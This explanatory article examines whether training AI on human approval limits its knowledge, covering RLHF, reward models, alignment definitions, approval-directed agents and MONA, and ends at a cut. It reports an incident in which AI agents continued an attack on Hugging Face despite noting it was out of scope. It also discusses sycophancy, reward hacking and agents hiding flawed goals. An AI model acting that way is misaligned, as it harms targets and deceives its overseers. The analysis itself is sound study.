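# Does training AI on human approval limit what it can learn?

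## How human approval is used to train AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare answers that the system has produced, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the system produce more answers of that kind. RLHF became famous through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022. It is the best-known form of *approval training*, which means any training whose reward depends on what people judge to be good. Researchers disagree about whether approval training restricts what a system can learn. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing where in the process people's opinions come in.

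### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks an AI system how an aeroplane wing produces lift. Answer A is that the wing pushes air downward, and the air pushes the wing up in return. Answer B is that air takes a longer path over the wing's curved top, so it must speed up to rejoin the air below, and fast air has low pressure. Many people learned B at school, but it is wrong. The air going over the top doesn't have to reach the back of the wing at the same time as the air below, and it actually gets there first.

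Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) from the American developer Anthropic gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens of text for its model Claude Opus 5. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can write either A or B, since people have written both many times. It may instead continue with ten more questions about aeroplanes, because questions in text often come in lists.

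Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how later training changes a model's output. He gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same base model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

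Models first learn to answer questions through fine-tuning on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which was used to make InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's model GPT-3. The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers, and built a set of about 13,000 prompts with answers attached. The model then learned to predict those answers just as it had learned to predict web pages. For the wing question, a contractor would write out the explanation they believed, which could be B, and the model would shift towards explaining things in that way.

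Writing answers is slow, and people can often judge an answer that they could not have written. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In the next stage, people therefore compare answers instead of writing them. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better of two. An engineer might spot a mistake in one answer, while another rater might prefer that answer because it matches what they remember from school and the alternative seems a bit thin.

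Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Any two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The developers' instructions to raters also mattered. They put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final tests.

### The reward model

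Nobody can read every answer that a model produces during training. The recorded choices therefore go into a *reward model*, a model that learns to predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs out of a fine-tuned language model by changing its last layer, so that it took in a prompt and an answer and put out a single number, the reward. Call the rewards of the two answers rA and rB. The rule that turns them into a prediction is

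P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that raters prefer A about 1/1.37, or 73%, of the time. A difference of 0 would give 50%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of −1 about 27%. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to both rewards would not change the prediction, and a reward of 1.5 has no meaning by itself.

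The reward model learns these numbers from the recorded choices. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If A's number is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is about 0.31 when the rater chose A and about 1.31 when the rater chose B. The procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the total is lowest when A's number is almost exactly 1 higher than B's.

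If 73 in 100 raters choose B, the same calculation gives −1, and the schoolbook mistake gets the higher reward. The reward is a prediction of what raters will choose, so truth affects it only as far as raters notice and care whether an answer is true.

Reward models predict raters' choices moderately well. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. The models predicted the fifth group's choices about 70% of the time, close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other.

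### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward instead of by example. The fine-tuned model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original fine-tuned model, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and training hard against it tends to expose its mistakes. If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, the system learns to explain lift as A does more often. If it scores B higher, the system more often repeats B's claim that the air flowing over the wing has to catch up with the air flowing under it.

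Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels. The raters' earlier opinions reached the model only through the reward model. A developer can then collect new human choices between the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, Schulman and Wu reported that the training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

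In 2022 OpenAI called RLHF its main technique for aligning the language models it had released. The method has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert describes current training after pretraining as many rounds of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the system directly from the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. This changes the engineering, but the training signal still comes from the preferences.

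### Rewards that no rater gives directly

A second AI model can choose between answers in place of a person. In the approach Anthropic named Constitutional AI, people write principles and an AI model rates answers by them. For the wing question, the AI judge would receive A and B with a principle such as "prefer the more accurate explanation", and its choice would replace a human rater's in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains Anthropic's current principles and states that it plays a crucial role in training. When Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, the company said that Claude uses it to make several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses".

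Principles can also be specific to a prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which break the quality of an answer into separate criteria. An AI judge scores each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into one reward. A rubric for the wing question might add a point for mentioning that the wing deflects air downward and subtract one for claiming that the two streams must rejoin. This rubric would reliably distinguish A from B if its writer knew the physics.

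The other common source of reward is a machine check. A *grounded reward* is measured from the consequences of an action, such as a test result or a won game, and a *verifiable reward* is a grounded reward that a program can check. "Explain lift" has no such check, but a request to calculate the lift on a particular wing does. For a wing of 20 square metres at 50 metres per second, with air density 1.2 and a lift coefficient of 0.5 (both in standard units), a program can compare the reply with 15,000 newtons without a human rating it.

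People still influence training that uses machine checks. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), their influence comes through the correct answer or test suite supplied with each task, whereas preference training puts human judgement into a reusable evaluator. The paper also explains that developers want alternatives to human raters because direct evaluation grows more expensive as models' chains of reasoning get longer, and because evaluators may need a model's help to find errors on tasks near or above expert level. Machine checks avoid these problems only on tasks that a program can check. Creative writing and open-ended questions may have several good answers, and no program can determine which is best.

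### How developers combine these sources

Lambert considers DeepSeek R1 the clearest publicly documented example of training that combines verifiable rewards with human preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. After a short warm-up on example solutions, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general requests. A final round of reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards for reasoning and reward models trained on human preferences for general behaviour. The reinforcement learning took about 5% as much computing as the pretraining.

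Training methods have changed since then. Lambert reports that several developers now train a set of specialist models and have one final model learn from all of them. He counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including those of DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as a sign that rubrics, AI judges and program checks all have a practical role in large-scale training.

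Anthropic was still using human choices to train its models in the summer of 2026, according to its documents from that time. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers, and says that training after pretraining aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the constitution. The company's training summary for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data for reinforcement learning among the kinds of text used in training. It also says that chats may be used for training when a user sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

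Neither the summary nor the card's account of the training process gives more detail than that, so readers can't tell how many of the preferences came from people and how many from AI judges, or what share of the total reward came from either. The training summary gives sizes only in very wide bands (the top one is "more than 10 trillion tokens"), and only for all the text combined. Anthropic is not unusual in this. According to Lambert, the developers of the most complex recent models have not released full details of their training. An outsider who finds a habit or blind spot in such a model therefore can't simply attribute it to human approval, because other rewards also shaped the model in unknown proportions.

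### What "limit" could mean

The argument that approval training limits AI systems is that a system rewarded only for what people judge to be good gets no reward for a good idea whose worth they fail to see. The system will therefore produce only ideas that its judges can already recognise as good.

"Limit" can stand for three quite different things here, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

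A *limit on knowledge* means that the model never acquires or represents a truth. This would happen if raters preferred the story of the rejoining air so consistently that the trained model had no trace of the correct account of lift. Neither rewording the question nor examining the model's inner workings would then reveal that account.

With a *limit on reporting*, the model represents the truth but does not state it. Such a model might correctly use the fact that wings push air downward when it writes a flight simulator, but still give the schoolbook story when asked how wings work, because raters used to reward that story. In 2022, when RLHF was OpenAI's main method, its researchers raised the worry that models might learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear instead of the truth. A user who sees only the answer can't distinguish this from ignorance, but the remedy is different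 because the truth is already in the model and needs to be drawn out.

A *limit on discovery* means that the model cannot learn truths that people do not already know. The usual example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that Leike and colleagues describe as one "that no human would have recommended". The move, the thirty-seventh of the second game, turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. If AlphaGo's only reward had been Go experts' opinion of each move, given before anyone knew who would win, it would presumably have learned to play a different move.

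## What "alignment" means in the field

The argument that approval limits AI systems is also made about *alignment*. Researchers use that word for several things, and the argument is much more plausible for some of them than for others. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that alignment is a relation, so a definition has to specify both what is being aligned and what it is being aligned with.

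### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, who used to run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave an influential definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He wrote that an AI system is aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In an interview with Daniel Filan, he called this property *intent alignment*.

Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for her employer because she believes he likes them, when he actually prefers oranges. Whether she was trying to do what he wants depends on how "what he wants" is read. On the reading that philosophers call *de re* ("about the thing"), the phrase means oranges, and she wasn't trying to buy oranges. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), she was trying to do whatever he wants but was mistaken about what that was. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading,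 so the assistant is aligned.

Telling her about the oranges would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because alignment in this sense concerns her motives, not her knowledge or ability. She can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a harmful side effect and still be aligned. Her motive still gives her reasons to learn. Christiano expects an aligned system to consider asking about the fruit, depending on how much the choice matters to H, how sure the system already is, and how annoying the question would be. He adds that the word "aligned" may be meaningless for a system too limited to recognise H or communicate with him. Intent alignment therefore requires some knowledge but doesn't limit how much more a system can have.

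Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. Both "what H wants" and the idea of a machine-learning system "trying" to do something need clarifying. He warns against equating a system's motive with the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. Similarly, a system trained on raters' approval isn't necessarily trying to win approval.

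A system can also know what its developers want but lack the motive to do it. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, one of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but then wrote that the agents should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Judging by what it wrote, that agent already knew OpenAI didn't want the exploit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, classed the attack as a misalignment incident.

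### Definitions based on behaviour

Leike and colleagues define the alignment problem by what a system does. They want agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". By this definition, if an assistant buys apples when her employer meant oranges, the mistake counts against her even if she was loyal.

They bring in intentions because they want machine learning to produce brilliant surprises like AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move, but not surprises like an agent exploiting a bug in its simulator. They think an agent has to understand what its user intends to produce the first kind and avoid the second. Alignment, as they use the word, is supposed to leave room for solutions like AlphaGo's move.

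Engineers also call a system aligned when it does its tasks well. Jha and colleagues call this sense *task reliability*, and on their definition a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. They say the InstructGPT paper uses this sense, because it called language models misaligned for being untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. If alignment means task reliability, ignorance that affects a task is a form of misalignment, and a perfectly aligned system would have all the knowledge its tasks required.

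Jha and colleagues contrast task reliability with *social judiciousness* (not creating or worsening harmful trends in society) and *takeover avoidance* (not pursuing undesirable effects in the real world). These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements improves its task reliability, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that the training also makes a potentially hostile system more competent.

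Recent reference works mostly emphasize intentions and objectives. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write in their survey, *AI Alignment*, that alignment research focuses more on AI systems' objectives than on their capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a misaligned system as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

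Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment more narrowly, as a system *knowingly* causing harm against its developers' intent. A system that jokes about death to a user without knowing the user is at a funeral has made a mistake and is not misaligned. But the paper's notion of knowing is unusually broad and covers the training process as well as the system. Suppose a system gives the schoolbook account of lift because raters rewarded it, and a student pilot is harmed by relying on it. This would seem to count as misalignment even if the system contains no trace of the correct account, because the source of the error was present in the training process. Under Christiano's definition, it would be an honest mistake if the system was trying to help.

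### Instructions, preferences and values

"What people want" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses six possible targets for alignment and finds problems with each.

A system aligned with *instructions* does exactly what a person tells it to do, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. A system aligned with *expressed intentions* would act on what Midas meant, but people also intend harmful things, or form intentions based on false beliefs. *Revealed preferences* are those a person's behaviour shows. They are easy to observe, but many different sets of goals could explain the same behaviour, and ignorance or addiction leads people to make choices that harm them. *Informed preferences* are what a person would want if they were rational and had the facts, but such a person can still want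 to hurt someone. *Interests* are what is objectively good for a person, but stealing may be in a person's interest. A system aligned with *values* does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours values because they can combine the other targets, but someone then has to choose the values. He thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, since people will keep disagreeing about which moral theory is true.

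Approval training comes closest to revealed preferences, because its data are raters' choices. Those can be far from informed preferences, as with the wing question from the previous section. Raters who pick the rejoining-air explanation reveal a preference for it, but most of them presumably want the true explanation and would change their minds after seeing film of air flowing over a wing. A system aligned with their informed preferences would give them the correct explanation, which would require knowing something they don't.

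*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) confirms that existing alignment efforts rely heavily on human preferences, but describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that preferences can serve as proxies for people's values but should not be the target of alignment. If that is right, a rater's choice is fallible evidence about what a system should do.

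### Whether a goal can limit intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could have a great deal of it and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

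The orthogonality thesis is a warning that a very intelligent system need not have goals that people would like. It also bears on the claim that alignment limits knowledge, because if nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence, so can the goal of doing what a person wants. A system could therefore be aligned with a person and be far better than that person at working things out.

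Some goals can limit a mind's intelligence or knowledge. Bostrom mentions a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. A goal of believing only what H believes would restrict knowledge more directly. A goal of doing what H wants doesn't restrict knowledge unless H wants that restriction.

Some people reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and feel moved to act on them. Bostrom draws some support from David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, but he doesn't depend on it. He argues that an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. If his critics were right, alignment could limit intelligence, since a system that faithfully served an operator with bad aims couldn't be intelligent enough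 to see that they were bad. But that limit would come from the operator's morals, not from raters' ability to recognise a good idea.

The thesis can't settle the dispute about approval training, because it is about which minds are possible, not which ones a given method produces. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Someone can accept that a brilliant and loyal system could exist and still think that rewarding a system for answers that raters prefer is a bad way to get one.

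### Alignment as a way of fitting a model

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, use "alignment" for a process instead of a property. They write θ for a model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and ω for a target. Two functions, f and g, put the model and the target on a common scale. Alignment is then any process that changes θ while taking into account the distance

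||f(θ) − g(ω)||

for example by making that distance as small as possible. If the target consists of observed human behaviour, the process is *empirical alignment*. If the target comes from axioms that someone laid down beforehand, it is *prescriptive alignment*.

Suppose a reward model predicts that 60% of raters will prefer the correct explanation of lift, when only 27% actually do. The distance between the prediction and the raters' actual preferences is 33 percentage points, and empirical alignment reduces it by lowering the correct explanation's score relative to the wrong one's. A model can therefore be perfectly aligned in the empirical sense even when most raters are wrong. Prescriptive alignment could instead start from the principle that the accurate explanation should always be preferred. The target would then be 100%, and reducing the distance of 40 points would raise the correct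 explanation's score. Defining alignment as a distance in this way doesn't involve motives.

*Forward* alignment happens during training, before deployment, and *backward* alignment happens during or after deployment. Rodemann and colleagues take these terms from a survey by Ji and colleagues but use backward alignment differently. In the survey, it means gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned and governing it accordingly. Rodemann and colleagues include such checks, but define backward alignment as changing the parameters of an already trained model.

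They classify RLHF as forward and empirical, Constitutional AI and DeepSeek R1's rule-based rewards for reasoning as forward and prescriptive, and refining a deployed model on new data as backward and empirical. They object only to the forward empirical kind, partly because they think it restricts scientific discovery, and say they don't oppose alignment as such.

### Similar representations and epistemic alignment

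Some researchers call a model aligned when it represents things in a similar way to people. They might ask people how similar a whale is to a shark and to a cow, and compare the ratings with the distances between the model's internal representations of the three animals. A close match wouldn't show that the model is trying to help anyone. It could even come with a limit on knowledge, if people grouped the whale with the shark and the model therefore failed to learn that whales are more closely related to cows. Raters see a model's answers, not its representations, so evidence that approval training restricts answers doesn't yet show that it makes representations more like people's. Großmann describes a related proposal called cognitive alignment, in which a model should weigh the factors in a decision as a person does, not merely predict the person's choice.

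*Epistemic alignment* is a recent term from the philosophy of science. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge (2026) uses it for a match between the objective researchers give a machine-learning system and what they seek for its own sake in their research, which may be truth, knowledge or understanding. His main example comes from particle physics. Physicists trained neural networks to compress and reconstruct images of particle jets, expecting the networks to fail on unusual images that might indicate unknown physics. Several results looked promising. Then a team swapped the roles of the ordinary and unusual images, and the network no longer detected anything odd. The unusual images had generally been more complex, and the measure of error had led the network to focus on bright pixels.

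Boge considers this worse than a deliberate compromise such as AlphaFold2, which accurately predicts protein structures without explaining how proteins fold. The physicists wrongly believed that their network was detecting anomalies, and such a mistake can take a long time to notice. No human rater was involved, so replacing raters with a calculation doesn't guarantee epistemic alignment. Boge's concept still fits the worry about approval well, because a laboratory that rewarded a research system for pleasing its raters, while believing that it was rewarding truth, would have made the same kind of error. The complaint would then be that the system was poorly aligned with truth, which is different from complaining that it was too closely aligned with people.

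### Three advisers and a museum panel

Suppose the head of a science museum believes the story of the rejoining air and asks an adviser to check a new panel that repeats it. A loyal adviser that knows more about flight tells him the panel is wrong. A flatterer tells him the panel is excellent. An adviser that wants control of the museum's accounts also corrects the panel, because being right makes people trust it.

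| Sense of "aligned" | Loyal assistant | Flatterer | Accurate adviser with hostile aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to do what he wants (Christiano) | Yes | No, unless he wants praise | No |
| Behaving as he intends (Leike and colleagues) | Yes | No, if he intended a real check | Yes, until it acts on its aims |
| Doing the task well (Jha and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, on this task |
| Matching what he approves of (empirical alignment) | No, if he dislikes the correction | Yes | No, if he dislikes the correction |

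Knowing more than the museum's head counts against an adviser only in the last row. The loyal assistant and the hostile one also get the same result there because they gave him the same correction, so his approval of that one answer can't show which of them means well.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses a definition based on economics, in which misalignment arises whenever someone gives a system the wrong objective *or* the system and the person it works for have different information. This would change whether the loyal assistant counts as aligned. Economists have good reasons to worry about unequal information, because the less informed party can't easily check the other's work. But taken literally, this definition makes every system that knows more than its user misaligned. "Alignment limits knowledge" would then be true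 by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about what training does to a model.

### The sense that the argument targets

The ceiling argument counts against forward empirical alignment that uses raters' judgements as its target. It doesn't show that a system trying to do what people want must know less than it otherwise could.

There is a good case that this distinction disappears in practice. Nobody can observe "trying" directly, so developers have to reward what people can see and judge. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that human feedback is the most commonly proposed way to encode human values in AI systems. Gabriel also questions the assumption that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards, because the method may affect which values they can encode. If the head of the museum can't tell a sound correction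 from a mistaken one, he can't use ratings to teach a system to prefer loyalty to flattery on the subject of flight. Every system trained this way would have the same weakness, whatever its developer meant by "aligned".

This is a strong point about existing systems, to the extent that their rewards come from approval, but it shows a fault in the training method rather than in the goal. Großmann, who doubts that anyone can solve alignment in general, describes reward models, preference data and written principles as proxies that may fail to capture what people intend. If raters' ignorance stops a system from telling people something they would want to know, the system isn't doing what they want. Anyone who cares about intent alignment has a reason to fix that, whether with better-informed raters or a different reward. If alignment itself were the cause, developers would have to choose between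 aligned systems and knowledgeable ones, and neither Christiano's definition nor the orthogonality thesis supports that idea. The reply is strongest against approval-directed agents, a proposed kind of system for which approval is the goal itself rather than a proxy.

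## What counts as human approval, and why some researchers chose it as a target

People can approve of something before or after they learn how it turned out. They can decide in seconds or think for hours, and they sometimes change their minds. Whether approval is a sensible training target depends heavily on which kind a developer uses.

### Five kinds of approval

Suppose an AI assistant recommends an unusual cake recipe to one user and tells a couple there is a 30% chance of rain on the day of their outdoor wedding. People could approve or disapprove of each answer in five ways.

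| Kind of approval | The cake | The forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rating | A baker skims the recipe and gives it 5 out of 10 | A reader gives a thumbs-down because "30%" sounds evasive |
| Choice between two answers | The baker picks a more familiar recipe instead | The reader prefers an answer that says it will stay dry |
| Rating after long consideration | The baker studies the recipe all afternoon and raises her rating to 6 | A meteorologist studies the charts for hours and decides that 30% is about right |
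| Report of how it turned out | Someone eats the cake and says it is delicious | It rains, and the couple complain about the forecast |
| Endorsement after reflection | The eater, who wants to cut down on sugar, wishes the assistant had suggested something else | The couple accept that 30% was an honest forecast |

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton use the word *prejudgement* for a rating that someone gives before anyone knows an action's consequences. In passages that *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) reproduces, they argue that prejudgement limits what a system can achieve, and they recommend grounded rewards instead. People can still provide these rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty.

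The baker's quick rating, her choice and her considered rating are all prejudgement, because she hasn't tasted the cake. If she studied the recipe for an afternoon, she might notice that it has far too much baking soda. But if she has never come across miso in a caramel cake, she may not realise that it works, however hard she thinks. Someone who eats the cake can judge it without knowing why it works. Approval and grounded reward overlap, because a system trained on eaters' reports gets its reward from human judgement but could still discover a recipe that no baker would have recommended.

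Waiting for the result has its own problems, because a single result can favour the worse forecast. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and forecasts are graded by the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 30% scores 0.09 on dry days and 0.49 on rainy days, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who says there is no chance of rain scores 0 on dry days and 1 on rainy days, for an average of 0.30. The first forecaster is better on average but scores worse whenever it stays dry, which is about seven days in ten. A reward based on results therefore needs many cases before it reliably favours the better forecaster.

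Endorsement after reflection can correct a hasty judgment of the result. The couple may still be annoyed about the rain but decide they prefer honest forecasts to comforting ones. This kind of approval is close to what Gabriel calls informed preferences. It is also the hardest kind to collect, because people reflect slowly and may change their minds a year later.

### How well judgement in advance predicts results

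Research ideas are a good test of prejudgement because experts can rate an idea before anyone tries it and then rate the result. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas from an earlier study. In that study, human experts and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each proposed new ways of prompting language models, and expert reviewers scored the proposals.

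The team recruited 43 researchers, asked which topics they preferred, and randomly assigned each of them an idea on one of those topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea without changing its core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. The team then recruited 58 reviewers, who scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

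Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ideas averaged 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards, the AI average fell to 4.1, while the human average stayed at 4.8. Scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality also fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas' final averages were lower on all four measures, but when the team counted each project once, these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

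The reviewers' comments explain some of the fall. Before there were results, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One called an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" and said it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once they had results, reviewers noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Another AI idea had excited reviewers partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who ran it used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas in all, but the gap remained when the team excluded those ideas.

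If a developer had trained an idea generator on the first round of scores, the training would have favoured the AI's ideas over people's, a preference the later scores don't support. But this mainly shows that experts overrate some weak ideas, whereas the ceiling argument depends on experts underrating good ones. The correlations between the two rounds are more relevant to whether they do. A correlation of 1 would mean the early scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't help predict them. For effectiveness, Si and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ideas. For excitement, the figures were −0.32 and 0.21.

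These correlations are too imprecise to prove that expert judgement is worthless. With only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54, and disagreement among reviewers pushes correlations towards zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so the study doesn't show how good current systems' ideas are, though its evidence about human reviewers is probably less dated.

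The second round of scores was still human opinion, though better informed. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared predictions with measured results. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards. The task was to predict which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests.

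Twenty-five experts in language research, five on each of five topics, judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as chance. Counting only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic raised this to 60.0%. The team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and equipped it to search older papers. It was right 64.4% of the time.

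With only 45 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset. Their system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585, so the experts might have done better on the rest too. And nine minutes is closer to a quick choice than to long consideration. Still, these were specialists working on their own topics, and they often favored the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one.

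GPT-4.1 without the extra training was also close to chance on the full set, so the improvement seems to have come from learning from results. That suggests a way to judge ideas before testing them without relying on human opinion, which is to train a forecaster on the results of earlier experiments. The system was right on 63.6% of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show clearly that it does better than chance.

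*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that cheap-to-run models trained this way can match or beat frontier models at the task. The paper proposes using them as reward models for AI agents that do research. It does not measure how much they would help in practice, and its data cover only language research.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

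If experts' advance judgement can be this unreliable, it may seem odd to want an AI system that follows it. Christiano proposed such a system in 2014, for reasons of safety. He imagined a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur, which chooses what to do in three steps:

1. Arthur considers the actions open to it.
2. For each action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it, from 0 to 1, if Hugh thought about it at length (for a few hours, say).
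3. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh could rate some actions and Arthur could learn to predict his ratings of the rest, so Hugh wouldn't have to spend hours on every action. Christiano suggested a few hours of thought instead of endless reflection because very long reflection might change what Hugh cares about in ways that are hard to predict.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across despite the risk. If Hugh would instead give 0.995 to a detour that wastes only a few minutes, Arthur takes the detour.

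The alternative is an agent with its own goal, which takes whatever action it expects will achieve that goal, whether or not Hugh would like the action. Christiano preferred Arthur largely because he thought the designers' mistakes would be less harmful and easier to notice. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because people would try to stop the agent if they noticed. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur merely does mediocre work, and Hugh will probably notice.

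Arthur also has no independent reason to protect its own design. If Hugh would approve, Arthur looks for its own flaws and fixes them, or helps hand the job of rating to someone wiser. Hugh's task is also easier than writing down a goal for a very powerful agent, which might require judging every future the agent could bring about. Christiano hoped that simple agents and simple overseers could improve together.

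The drawback is that Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. Christiano accepted that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh would rate highest after a few hours' thought, rather than the best possible moves. Christiano conceded that if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, it may be unable to use all its intelligence to make excellent plans. He called this a serious problem, but said people could fix it by trial and error.

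This need not limit what Arthur knows. Arthur could know that sacrificing its queen wins the game in twelve moves, and could explain this to Hugh if Hugh would approve of hearing it. But if Hugh would still think the sacrifice was a mistake, Arthur wouldn't play it.

Besides limiting Arthur, Hugh's errors could mislead it. A thorough search through possible actions might find one that Hugh rates highly only because its description confuses or manipulates him. Christiano suggested that Arthur should also choose its internal steps of reasoning by Hugh's approval, so that it would never search for such errors. This would be demanding for Hugh, who would have to judge reasoning as well as actions.

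### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They were particularly concerned with hacks that take several steps, because an early step can look harmless and people may not understand the whole plan.

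Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. It tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

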